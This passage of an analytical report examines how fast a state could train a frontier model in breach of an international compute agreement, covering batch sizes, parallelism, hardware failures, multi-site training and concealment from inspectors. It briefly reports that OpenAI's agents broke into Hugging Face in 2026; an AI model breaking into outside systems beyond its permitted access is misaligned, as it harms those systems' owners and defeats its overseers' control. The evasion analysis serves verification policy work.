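The upper limit would also change under an agreement, because g would fall if research slowed down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If that is right, an agreement that took away most of this compute would slow progress in algorithms as well as limiting the size of models. With algorithms frozen and chips still improving 1.35x a year, the longest worthwhile run would be

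L = 1 / ln 1.35 = 3.3 years

With the newer figure of 1.49x for chips, the limit would be 2.5 years. If the agreement only halved the growth rate of algorithms, it would be 14 months. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, waiting would bring no benefit, so the calculation would set no limit.

If the limit on run length is long, a developer can make up for a lack of chips by training for longer. A thousand hidden H100s running at 40% utilisation would do about 9×10^24 FLOP in 8.6 months and about 4×10^25 in 3.3 years, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

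An agreement that limits training runs but does not restrict research might not change g very much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes algorithmic progress largely to ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may take over relatively early. Progress could then speed up even while the agreement held. The limit on run length would stay short, but the state would need less compute each year to train the same model. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would have to keep lowering the permitted amount of compute, and controls on compute would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

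The company in Sevilla's calculation wants the most compute by a certain date, but a state may want one particular model as early as possible. This is the astronomers' problem of finishing a fixed amount of work soonest, and the threshold is again 1/g. If the run would take less than 1/g years with today's chips and methods, the state finishes soonest by starting today. The threshold is 8.6 months at 2025 growth rates and 3.3 years if algorithms stop improving. A stricter agreement on research therefore gives a state less reason to delay a violation in the hope of better technology.

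A state that already has its chips also resembles a developer who rents them, a case that Sevilla and colleagues mention but don't analyse in depth. A renter pays by the chip-hour, so a thousand chips for a day cost the same as a hundred chips for ten days. Because rental prices fall over time, the renter does best to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. The state pays no rent, so it has no reason to wait for prices to fall. But it too can shorten a run by using more chips at little extra cost, up to the size of its stock. In an open breakout, where speed matters most, it would use every chip that could help speed up the run.

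Secrecy may favour longer runs. If inspectors count chips and can only notice a large shortfall, a small cluster that runs for years is harder to detect than a large one that runs for weeks.

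## How far larger batches can shorten a run

A state that wants to finish a training run in weeks has to use many chips on it at once. But the updates have to happen one after another, because each builds on the last, and training Llama took about a million of them at about six seconds each.

Extra chips can shorten such a run in two ways. They can share the work of each update so that it takes less than six seconds, which helps until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. They can also process more data in each update, so that the run needs fewer updates. Developers usually choose the second way because it is simple. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and then the groups average their results.

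A larger batch gives a more reliable direction in which to shift the weights, so the developer can take bigger steps. Past a certain size, the direction is already reliable and the extra data is mostly wasted. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is far better than a poll of ten, but asking 100,000 people instead of 10,000 hardly changes the result.

### The critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that point lies. Their model of the trade-off comes down to two formulas:

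S = S_min × (1 + B*/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B*)

A run with batch size B needs S updates to reach a given quality, so the chips process a total amount of data E = B × S. S_min is the fewest updates that could reach that quality, which a run only approaches with enormous batches. E_min is the least data that could reach it, which a run only approaches with tiny batches. The critical batch size, B*, is E_min divided by S_min. At this batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data.

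The formulas come from a calculation of how much one update improves the model. For each example, the chips compute a gradient, which is a list giving the direction and strength of the change in each weight that would improve the prediction. Gradients differ from one example to the next, and averaging them over a batch cancels part of the difference. McCandlish and colleagues found that the improvement from one update is the largest possible improvement divided by (1 + B*/B), where B* is roughly the batch size at which the remaining noise is as strong as the signal:

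B* ≈ variance of the gradient between examples ÷ squared length of the true gradient

The variance here is summed over all the weights. The true gradient is the average over all the data, which would take far too long to compute, but a developer can estimate its squared length and the variance by comparing two batch sizes. The squared length of a batch's gradient is, on average, the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance divided by B. If the batch gradient's squared length averages 11 for batches of 1,000 examples and 2 for batches of 10,000, the variance is 10,000 and the squared length of the true gradient is 1, so B* is about 10,000 examples. This takes almost no extra computation, because each group of chips already computes the gradient for its own small share of the batch before the gradients are averaged.

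### What a shorter run costs

The table applies the formulas to an 80-day run, about as long as Llama's, that starts with a batch a quarter of the critical size. The time per update is held constant, so doubling the batch size requires twice as many chips.

| Batch size | Chips | Updates, relative to S_min | Length of run | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B*/4 | 1x | 5 | 80 days | 1x |
| B*/2 | 2x | 3 | 48 days | 1.2x |
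| B* | 4x | 2 | 32 days | 1.6x |
| 2B* | 8x | 1.5 | 24 days | 2.4x |
| 4B* | 16x | 1.25 | 20 days | 4x |
| 8B* | 32x | 1.13 | 18 days | 7.2x |

Raising the batch size from B*/4 to 4B* takes 16 times the chips, makes the run four times shorter and uses four times the compute. The first quadrupling of chips saves 48 days and uses 60% more compute, while the second saves only 12 days and multiplies the compute by 2.5. No batch size can bring this run below 16 days.

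It is a strong assumption that the time per update stays the same, because 16 times as many chips must then process 16 times as much data in the same six seconds, including the time they spend averaging their results. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, called this realistic for Google's clusters over a range of batch sizes. Those clusters were far smaller than today's, and the network connecting the chips also imposes a limit.

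Larger batches shorten a run only for a state that has chips to spare. If all its chips are already busy, a batch four times as large takes four times as long to process, but the number of updates falls by less than a factor of four. Going from B*/4 to B* on the same chips would lengthen the 80-day run to 128 days.

### The 2018 experiments

McCandlish and colleagues tested their model on image classifiers, small image generators, a language model and game-playing systems. They trained each at many batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate (the step size at each update) for each batch size. They recorded how many updates and how much data each run needed to reach the same score. The results usually fitted the predicted curve well.

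Averaged over training, the critical batch size was 40 images for the simplest image generator, 15,000 for a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and 3 million frames for a system that played a one-on-one version of the video game Dota. The estimate from gradient noise was usually within a factor of ten of the measured value, although it was 20 times too low for both image generators. A developer can use the estimate to decide whether to try batches of thousands of examples or millions, but it is too rough to predict a run's length.

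Shallue and colleagues at Google trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, and counted the updates each needed to reach a fixed error on data it had not trained on. In every combination, doubling a small batch halved the number of updates. The gains shrank as batches grew, and eventually larger batches made no difference.

Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence that large batches necessarily make the finished model worse. They traced many of the conflicting results in earlier studies to how the comparisons were set up. Small batches do better when every run gets the same amount of data, because they allow more updates, while large batches do better when every run gets the same number of updates, because they use more data. Some earlier studies had also tuned the learning rate at one batch size and adjusted it for the others by a rule of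 thumb, but Shallue and colleagues found that the common rules did not hold for all models or batch sizes.

A faster run therefore requires retuning. One image classifier could not reach its target at the largest batch sizes until the researchers added another technique to prevent overfitting. A state could do some of this tuning on small models before diverting any chips, but it would still risk a failed start if the settings did not carry over.

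### Critical batch sizes in language models

The language model McCandlish tested in 2018 had a critical batch size of about 100,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama with batches 160 times as large. McCandlish's model was tiny and used an older design, so its critical batch size can't be assumed to apply to modern runs.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size in two open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They resumed training from copies of each model saved at different points, running each copy with several batch sizes for another 2 billion tokens per batch size. They looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss (the measure of prediction error) within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches.

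The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models. The noise estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude, a much larger error than in 2018. Merrill and colleagues point out that the estimate was derived for a simpler training algorithm than the ones language-model developers use.

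Their figure is close to Meta's batch of 16 million tokens. But they defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that loses almost no performance when the amount of data is fixed, while a run at the B* in the formulas needs twice the minimum data. That B* is therefore probably larger than 17 million tokens, perhaps several times larger.

Another estimate comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used their rule to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens:

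B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

D is the total number of training tokens. For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives a B* of about 36 million, although this extrapolates to a hundred times more tokens than the largest of those runs used. The rule also implies that with ten times the data, B* grows only about threefold, so even with the larger batch the run needs more than three times as many updates.

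The next table shows what these estimates would mean for Llama. The last row assumes that Merrill's threshold corresponds to 25% more data than the minimum, which is a guess.

| B* (tokens) | Basis | With 4x the chips | With 16x the chips | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | Merrill's threshold taken as B* | 50 days | 43 days | 40 days |
| 36 million | Zhang's rule | 38 days | 28 days | 24 days |
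| 64 million | Merrill's threshold as B*/4 | 32 days | 20 days | 16 days |

Larger batches alone could therefore have shortened Llama's 80 days by a factor of between two and five. A run on 16 times as many chips would have used 4 to 8.5 times as much compute. Finishing a run of this size in a week would also require faster updates or a model that needs less training.

The biggest gap in this evidence is model size. Merrill's larger model had 7 billion weights, compared with Llama's 405 billion. McCandlish and colleagues expected size to matter only indirectly, because larger models reach a lower loss and B* rises as the loss falls. But Shallue and colleagues found that narrower versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could use larger batches than wider ones. If that holds for frontier models, the first row of the table may be closer to the truth than the last.

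The training algorithm also affects how large a batch is useful. In Shallue's experiments, adding momentum, which lets each update build on the direction of earlier ones, made no difference at small batch sizes but allowed much larger batches before the gains shrank. Merrill and colleagues did not compare algorithms, so a state with a better algorithm than theirs might have a higher B* and a shorter minimum run than the table suggests.

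### Growing the batch during the run

Because the critical batch size rises during training, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-weight model. They began with 1,024 documents per update and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The run covered about 660 billion tokens, including a short final stage.

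| Run | Updates saved | Final loss | Error on question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| Growing from 1,024 to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 documents throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Growing the batch cut the number of updates by 43% without using more data. The final loss was slightly better than with small batches, but scores on the question-answering tests were slightly worse. These are small differences between single runs, so it is safest to treat the results as about equal. The saving would be larger in a longer run, because more of the run would use the largest batch. With the 4 trillion tokens that the model's developers originally used, the same schedule would save about 70% of the updates.

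The early stage uses only a small part of the data but has its own minimum duration. If a run like Llama followed Merrill's schedule, the first 503 billion tokens would take about 80,000 updates, or five and a half days at six seconds each. Smaller batches may make updates somewhat faster, but adding data to each update would not shorten this stage much.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that in current pretraining one particular batch size minimises the total data needed, and that both smaller and larger batches need more. This disputes part of McCandlish's 2018 model, in which the smallest batch always needs the least data. The best batch size rises as the loss falls, which is another reason to enlarge batches during a run. If the paper is right, a developer whose batches are too small can save both time and compute by enlarging them, and has to trade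 one for the other only beyond the best size.

### Training in minutes: the MLPerf results

Chipmakers regularly announce that they have trained a very large language model in a few minutes. These claims come from MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures "how fast systems can train models to a target quality metric" (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*).

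The largest model in the latest MLPerf Training round, version 6.1 of November 2026, is DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token (Hardwareluxx, *MLPerf Training v6.0*). Its fastest time was 1.38 minutes, on 10,240 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Hardwareluxx, *MLPerf Training v6.1*). The June round also included Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, but NVIDIA (2026) does not list it among November's seven tests.

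| Round | Model | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 965 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 512 GB200 | 27.6 | 236 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB200 | 3.34 | 456 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 276 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 | 71 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 TPUv7 | 1.70 | 232 |
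| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 1.53 | 209 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | 236 |

The GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin are successive Nvidia products, and the TPUv7 is Google's. Hardwareluxx lists the June times for DeepSeek-V3 in seconds, but they are in minutes, because Nvidia reports the same figure of 2.02 for the 8,192 GB300s in minutes.

These minutes cover only a very small part of a real training run. The Llama test starts from a partly trained model, as xpu.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* explains, and stops at a later checkpoint. Hardwareluxx also says that the benchmarks train language models only in part. The target can't be far beyond the starting point, because the Llama test used 965 chip-hours while Meta reported 30.84 million for the whole run. Even if a GB200 did five times the work of one of Meta's H100s, the test would do only about 1/6,400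 of the work in Meta's run.

Starting from a partly trained model also makes large batches look more effective than they would be over a whole run, because it skips the early stage, when the critical batch size is small. A two-minute test will rarely be interrupted by a breakdown, whereas Meta's run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours.

The results are more useful as evidence of how many extra chip-hours a faster run takes. In June, 16 times as many GB200s trained DeepSeek-V3 8.3 times faster, using 1.9 times the chip-hours. That is a larger speedup than in the worked example, where 16 times the chips made the run only four times faster. Some of the extra chip-hours come from larger batches and some from communication between chips, but the times alone don't show how much comes from each. Each added chip speeds up the run less as the cluster grows. In November, going from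 8,192 GB300s to 10,240, an increase of 25%, made training only 11% faster.

### Judging a claimed speed-up

If a developer claims to have cut a run from three months to nine days by using larger batches, the first thing to check is how the batch sizes before and after compare with the critical batch size, B*. According to the 2018 formulas, a tenfold cut is possible only if the original batch was no more than a ninth of B*. An unusually small starting batch makes the speed-up look large and the extra compute look small, but a developer that already trains near B* can't repeat it, because even an unlimited number of chips would only about halve the number of updates.

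If both runs used the same kind of chip, the extra compute can be calculated from the number of chips and the days each run took. If the faster run used hardly any more compute, the original batch was well below B* or something else improved at the same time. Between the June and November rounds of MLPerf, the time on 8,192 GB300s fell from 2.02 minutes to 1.53. Hardwareluxx attributes much of the improvement between rounds to better software.

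How closely the final quality matched depends on the measure. Merrill's run with large batches throughout used 75% fewer updates than the small-batch run. Its final loss was only 0.1% higher, but its error on the question-answering tests was 2% higher. A company might not accept the lower quality in exchange for fewer updates, but a state racing against inspectors probably would.

Progress is slow near the end of training, so a small loss of quality can take a long time to make up. The fairest comparison is to keep training the faster run until it matches the slower one on the same test, and to include the extra updates in its length.

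## How many chips can work on one run

The other way to shorten a run is to keep the batch the same and have more chips share the work of each update. Ten times as many chips as Meta used for Llama could do the arithmetic for each update in 0.6 seconds instead of 6, but they would have more data to exchange and a tenth of the time to do it.

### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers, about a hundred in the largest models. Text passes through the layers in order, in the form of long lists of numbers called activations, and each layer multiplies the activations by its own table of weights. Developers can divide this work among chips by data, by layer, within a layer or by expert, and they usually combine several of these methods.

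Dividing by data, the method behind larger batches, gives each group of chips a full copy of the model, and the groups average their results once per update. When developers divide by layer, one group handles the first few layers and passes its activations to the group that handles the next few. Dividing within a layer gives each chip a slice of the layer's weights, so the chips must combine partial results after almost every multiplication. Developers can divide by expert only in models like DeepSeek-V3, which send each token to a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. Different chips then hold different experts.

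Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how many numbers a cluster must send per update under each method. In the table, N is the number of weights, B is the batch size in tokens, d is the number of activations per token passed between layers, and f is the larger number of activations per token inside a layer.

| Division | Numbers sent per update |
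|---|---|
| By data | 2 × N × (copies − 1) |
| By layer | 2 × B × d × (stages − 1) |
| Within a layer | about 8 × B × layers × √(d × f × slices) |
| By expert | about 2 × B × d × layers × (1 − 1/groups) |

Epoch AI reports that Falcon-180B's developers used 4,096 chips, dividing the work 64 ways by data, 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within each layer. With a batch of about 4 million tokens, the chips sent roughly 23 trillion numbers per update for the division by data, less than 1 trillion for the division by layer, and about 115 trillion for the division within layers, counted across all 80 layers. With so few slices, the last figure comes from a simpler formula than the one in the table. Developers therefore keep traffic within layers on the very fast links between neighbouring chips.

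Combining the methods greatly reduces traffic between chips. Multiplying the number of parts each method divides the work into gives the number of chips, while traffic grows only with the sum of those numbers. If Falcon's training had been divided 4,096 ways by data alone, the chips would have sent about ten times as many numbers.

Dividing a model by layer instead creates idle time. If the whole batch moved through Falcon's eight stages together, seven of the eight would be idle at any moment, so developers cut the batch into pieces that follow one another through the stages. With 32 pieces, the idle share falls to 18%, and newer schedules remove almost all the idle time.

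### Why moving data overtakes arithmetic

When the sides of two square matrices double, multiplying them takes eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much reading and writing to memory. Spreading a run over more chips gives each chip smaller matrices, so memory access takes longer relative to the arithmetic. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, arithmetic and memory access take equal time when the matrices are about 900 numbers on a side, and below that size the chip has to wait for its memory.

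The network sets a much tighter limit than the memory. A machine with eight H100s can read from its own memory about 33 times as fast as it can receive data from other machines. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that such a machine needs a block of weights about 26,000 numbers on a side to keep the network from slowing its arithmetic.

From these minimum sizes they derived how many machines can work efficiently on one model. The number is proportional to batch size × weights ÷ layers. The compute a model needs grows faster than this, with the square of its weights, because a larger model also needs more training data. Their rule is 20 tokens per weight, or 120 × N² FLOP in total. Putting the two together gives

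largest efficient run ∝ (run length × batch size ÷ layers)²

A three-month training run on H100s, with a batch of 4 million tokens and a 100-layer model, can use at most 2×10^28 FLOP, about 40 times as much as Grok 4. The limit is defined as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A simulation in the same study, which searched for the fastest way to divide each run, gave the same figure.

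A run can use more chips than this limit, but utilisation then falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With 16 times as many chips, the run might finish six to eight times faster.

Latency, the delay before any data arrives or any calculation starts, can't be overcome that way. Each update requires a forward and a backward pass through the layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication. A model with Llama's 126 layers therefore needs at least 4.5 milliseconds per update, or about an hour and a quarter for a million updates. Meta's updates took over a thousand times longer, so latency doesn't limit runs of this size. It would rule out a three-month run only at about 2×10^31 FLOP.

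Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect these limits to be right only to within a factor of ten or a hundred, because they depend on the square of several uncertain quantities. Their model is optimistic because it leaves out breakdowns and some of the communication in real models. But they also made the cautious assumption that batch sizes grow slowly as models grow. Using a rule from Zhang and colleagues in which batch sizes grow faster, Epoch AI puts the limit for a three-month run at about 3×10^30 FLOP.

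### Shorter runs and newer chips

Because run length is squared in the formula, a run a third as long can use at most a ninth as much compute. The shorter run has less time, and it also trains a smaller model, whose work can't be split across as many chips.

Newer hardware raises the limit mainly by joining more chips with fast links. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips and the H100 in machines of eight. Each GB200 does arithmetic about two and a half times as fast as an H100, but its share of the rack's outside bandwidth is the same 400 gigabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* If the rack is treated as one machine, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat eight H100s, their formula gives a limit of about 2×10^29 FLOP for a three-month run, ten times the H100 limit. Nobody appears to have checked this figure with a simulation.

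The table applies the formula to both, with the same batch of 4 million tokens.

| Run length | Largest efficient run, H100 | H100s at peak speed | Largest efficient run, GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2×10^28 FLOP | 2.5 million | 2×10^29 FLOP |
| One month | 2×10^27 | 830,000 | 2×10^28 |
| One week | 1×10^26 | 190,000 | 1×10^27 |
| One day | 2×10^24 | 27,000 | 3×10^25 |

A larger batch lets a run use proportionally more chips, up to the critical batch size. Llama's batch of 16 million tokens was four times the one assumed here. For a model of its size and depth, the formula gives about 250,000 H100s, 15 times as many as Meta used. If utilisation stayed at 40%, that many chips would cut Llama's 69 days to about four and a half, with the same number of updates.

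Utilisation would probably fall a little, as it did when Meta doubled its cluster. If each further doubling reduced it by the same 5% or so, in relative terms, utilisation would be about 34% at 250,000 chips, and the run would take a little over five days. This is an extrapolation from theory and two data points, because no published run has used that many chips to train a model of this size.

Raising the limit much further would take both faster links and lower latency. In the simulations, cutting all latencies tenfold raised the H100's limit from 2×10^28 FLOP to 10^29, and joining all the chips with links as fast as those inside a machine raised it to 4×10^29. Doing both raised it to 5×10^31. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

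### Breakdowns

The simulations assume that chips never fail. Llama's run had 419 unexpected stops, which Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts to one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a run on a million would have one every three minutes.

Estimates of the failure rate vary widely. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures for a typical chip, counting only faults in the chip itself. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, or about 8,000 chip-hours per failure. Llama's chips were six times as reliable as that, perhaps because Meta gave that run special care. At 8,000 chip-hours per failure, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every five minutes.

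After a failure, the chips go back to the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeat the work done since. Saving often takes time, and saving rarely means repeating more work. If c is the time to save, t the time between saves and F the average time between failures, then

share of time lost = c/t + t/(2F)

which is smallest when t = √(2cF). For Llama, Epoch AI estimates that a checkpoint held 4.9 terabytes and took about 2.4 seconds to write. The best interval between saves was then about four minutes, and saving and repeated work would have cost 2.1% of the time. The same model on 100,000 chips would lose about 5%, and on a million chips about 16%.

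Chips can also save their state in each other's memory, which is much faster than writing to storage. Epoch AI estimates that sending four copies would take 0.32 seconds, which lowers the loss on a million chips to about 6%. It calculates that saving to storage would take as long as the gap between failures at 70 million chips, and that saving to other chips' memory would reach that point at 560 million. A run near either size would make hardly any progress, so practical clusters would have to be far smaller. Epoch AI still concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs.

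The formula leaves out restart time, which is the bigger loss at large scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta run on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. For 100,000 chips, it puts the time between failures at 18 minutes and the restart at up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds on 98,000, and the first update after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

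To avoid restarting the whole cluster when a chip fails, Meta's engineers divided it into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. Only the failed chip's group goes offline, and the others carry on with a smaller batch. The repaired group copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins at the next update. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%. The engineers found no significant loss of quality, but they tested for this on only 256 chips.

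Restarts also set a minimum length for a run. The number of failures depends on chip-hours, so doubling the chips halves the run's length but leaves about as many failures, each of which stops the whole cluster. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours imply about 600 failures. At ten minutes each, restarts alone would take more than four days, however many chips shared the work. At three minutes each, they would take about 31 hours. For a state trying to finish a large run in a week, good recovery software could matter more than another 100,000 chips.

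Some faults don't stop the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a single slow chip can hold back thousands of others while appearing to work normally. In the 32,000-chip run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions. The engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

### Training across several sites

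A cluster of 100,000 chips spans several buildings. In the Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a message takes 30 times as long to reach a chip in another building as one in the same rack. Meta's engineers therefore keep each copy of the model within one building, or part of one, so that only the averaging across copies, which happens once per update, has to cross between buildings.

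The same approach can work over much longer distances. Epoch AI reports that the buildings Google used for Gemini 2.5 were close together; in May 2025, however, Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI also analysed a hypothetical run of 5×10^28 FLOP, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States along 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each update would take about 4.8 seconds and the exchange between sites would take about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would grow by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

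This result depends on updates being slow. If each update took half a second, the same 0.22-second exchange after it could add more than 40% to the length of the run. Faster fibre would shorten the exchange, because most of that time is spent sending data through the connection. The signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the network, an unavoidable delay that adds up to less than seven hours over a million updates.

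Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for sites to exchange data at every update. At a typical home upload speed, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers instead let each site train its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 to 500 updates before the sites combine their changes. They also reduce the amount of data sent by rounding the numbers to fewer digits or sending only the largest changes.

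Training is less efficient when sites combine their changes less often, because their copies of the model drift apart. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so eight equal sites would train about five times as fast as one. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster, but this extrapolates a long way from a result for eight sites.

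The largest finished training runs over the internet used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. One of them trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the start-up Prime Intellect. Its sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes combining their results. At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion weights on the largest active network that Epoch AI found. That network did about 9×10^17 useful FLOP per second, roughly 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. At that speed it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days and Grok 4's total in almost 18 years.

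Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. That forecast has little bearing on a government, which could connect a few large sites with its own fibre.

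### What one site can supply

The largest sites now hold more chips than Llama could have used efficiently. The table shows how long a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take if every chip worked on it at 40% utilisation.

| Site | Date | H100e | Power | Days for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus (xAI) | March 2025 | ≈200,000 | 300 MW | 72 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | December 2025 | ≈300,000 | — | 48 |
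| Colossus 2 (xAI) | September 2026 | ≈950,000 | 946 MW | 15 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the Colossus figures, and Epoch AI gives the New Carlisle figure. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation by power. Its chip count here is estimated from its 946 MW of power, at the roughly one million H100e per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes for GB200 racks. The estimate could be well off if xAI uses other chips or if the 946 MW includes much besides computing.

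Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading sites had grown 2.5x a year since 2019, half of it from more chips and half from better ones. If that growth continued, the largest site in mid-2030 would have two million chips and need 9 GW of power. They expect power to be the main obstacle, which gives companies a reason to spread runs over several sites.

In a week, a site like Colossus 2 could do about 2×10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of what the data-movement formula allows for GB200 racks. The supply of chips therefore limits runs of a week or longer at today's largest sites more than the network between the chips does. The two limits are equal only for runs of about a day.

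## The time before and after the main run

If a state can cut the main run to a week or two, the stages before and after it may take longer than the run itself. These stages add to the time to completion only if the state has to do them after diverting the chips, and it can do much of the work earlier.

| Stage | What sets its length | Do more chips shorten it? | Can it happen before the diversion? |
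|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips and power | Transport, wiring, electricity supply | No, a larger stock takes longer to move | The building and power, yes; the move, no |
| Installing software | Finding faults on the actual machines | No | Writing the code, yes; trying it at full size, no |
| Preparing data | Collecting and cleaning text, generating more | Only when generating text | Yes |
| Small test runs | Rounds of experiments, each building on the last | Partly | Yes, up to the size the agreement permits |
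| Main run | Compute and the number of updates | Yes, up to a point | No |
| Post-training | Tuning, and the length of reinforcement-learning tasks | Partly | Practice on small models, yes; the rest, no |
| Testing | Length of the tests, people's time | Partly | Writing the tests, yes |

Few developers publish dates for a whole project, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's main pretraining stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.1×10^24 FLOP at six FLOP per weight per token. That is just above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so the project is close to the smallest that the treaty would forbid.

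Training a reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 H100s took 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, including crashes, and post-training took the other nine. In post-training, the team first trained on worked examples, trying four step sizes in parallel on 256 chips each. This took 36 hours, plus about 12 more to test the results and choose a version. Training on pairs of better and worse answers needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning then took about five days.

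Ten times as many chips might have cut the 47 days to about a week. They would have saved much less of the nine days, because the four trial runs were already done in parallel and the team had to judge the results of one stage before starting the next.

### What a state can do in advance

The Olmo calendar starts with a working cluster, but a state that moves its chips somewhere new also needs a building with cooling and electricity. Epoch AI assumes roughly one gigawatt per million H100e for recent racks, so 100,000 H100e need about 100 MW. The state would have to arrange that supply well ahead, perhaps under the pretext of an ordinary data centre. It could start training before the last chips arrive, though. The Olmo team trained on 512 chips for the first nine and a half days and then on 1,024.

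Getting established software to run in a new place can take skilled engineers weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI halted much of its frontier work until it had secured its systems. OpenAI says it reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. About a month later, many were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI wanted containment rather than speed. A state in a hurry would skip some of those checks, but it would also be working with machines it had just moved.

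Data is the easiest part to prepare early, because cleaning text needs few AI chips and doesn't look suspicious. Developers also train on text written by other models, and generating it takes far more computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Olmo project spent 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer generating such text. By their estimates, this used about as much electricity as all the final Olmo training runs together. Generating text is an ordinary use of an AI model, so a state could do it on permitted chips unless the agreement restricted that use too.

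### Experiments, and who can skip them

Final training runs account for a small part of what AI companies spend on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research computing, including about $500 million on final runs.

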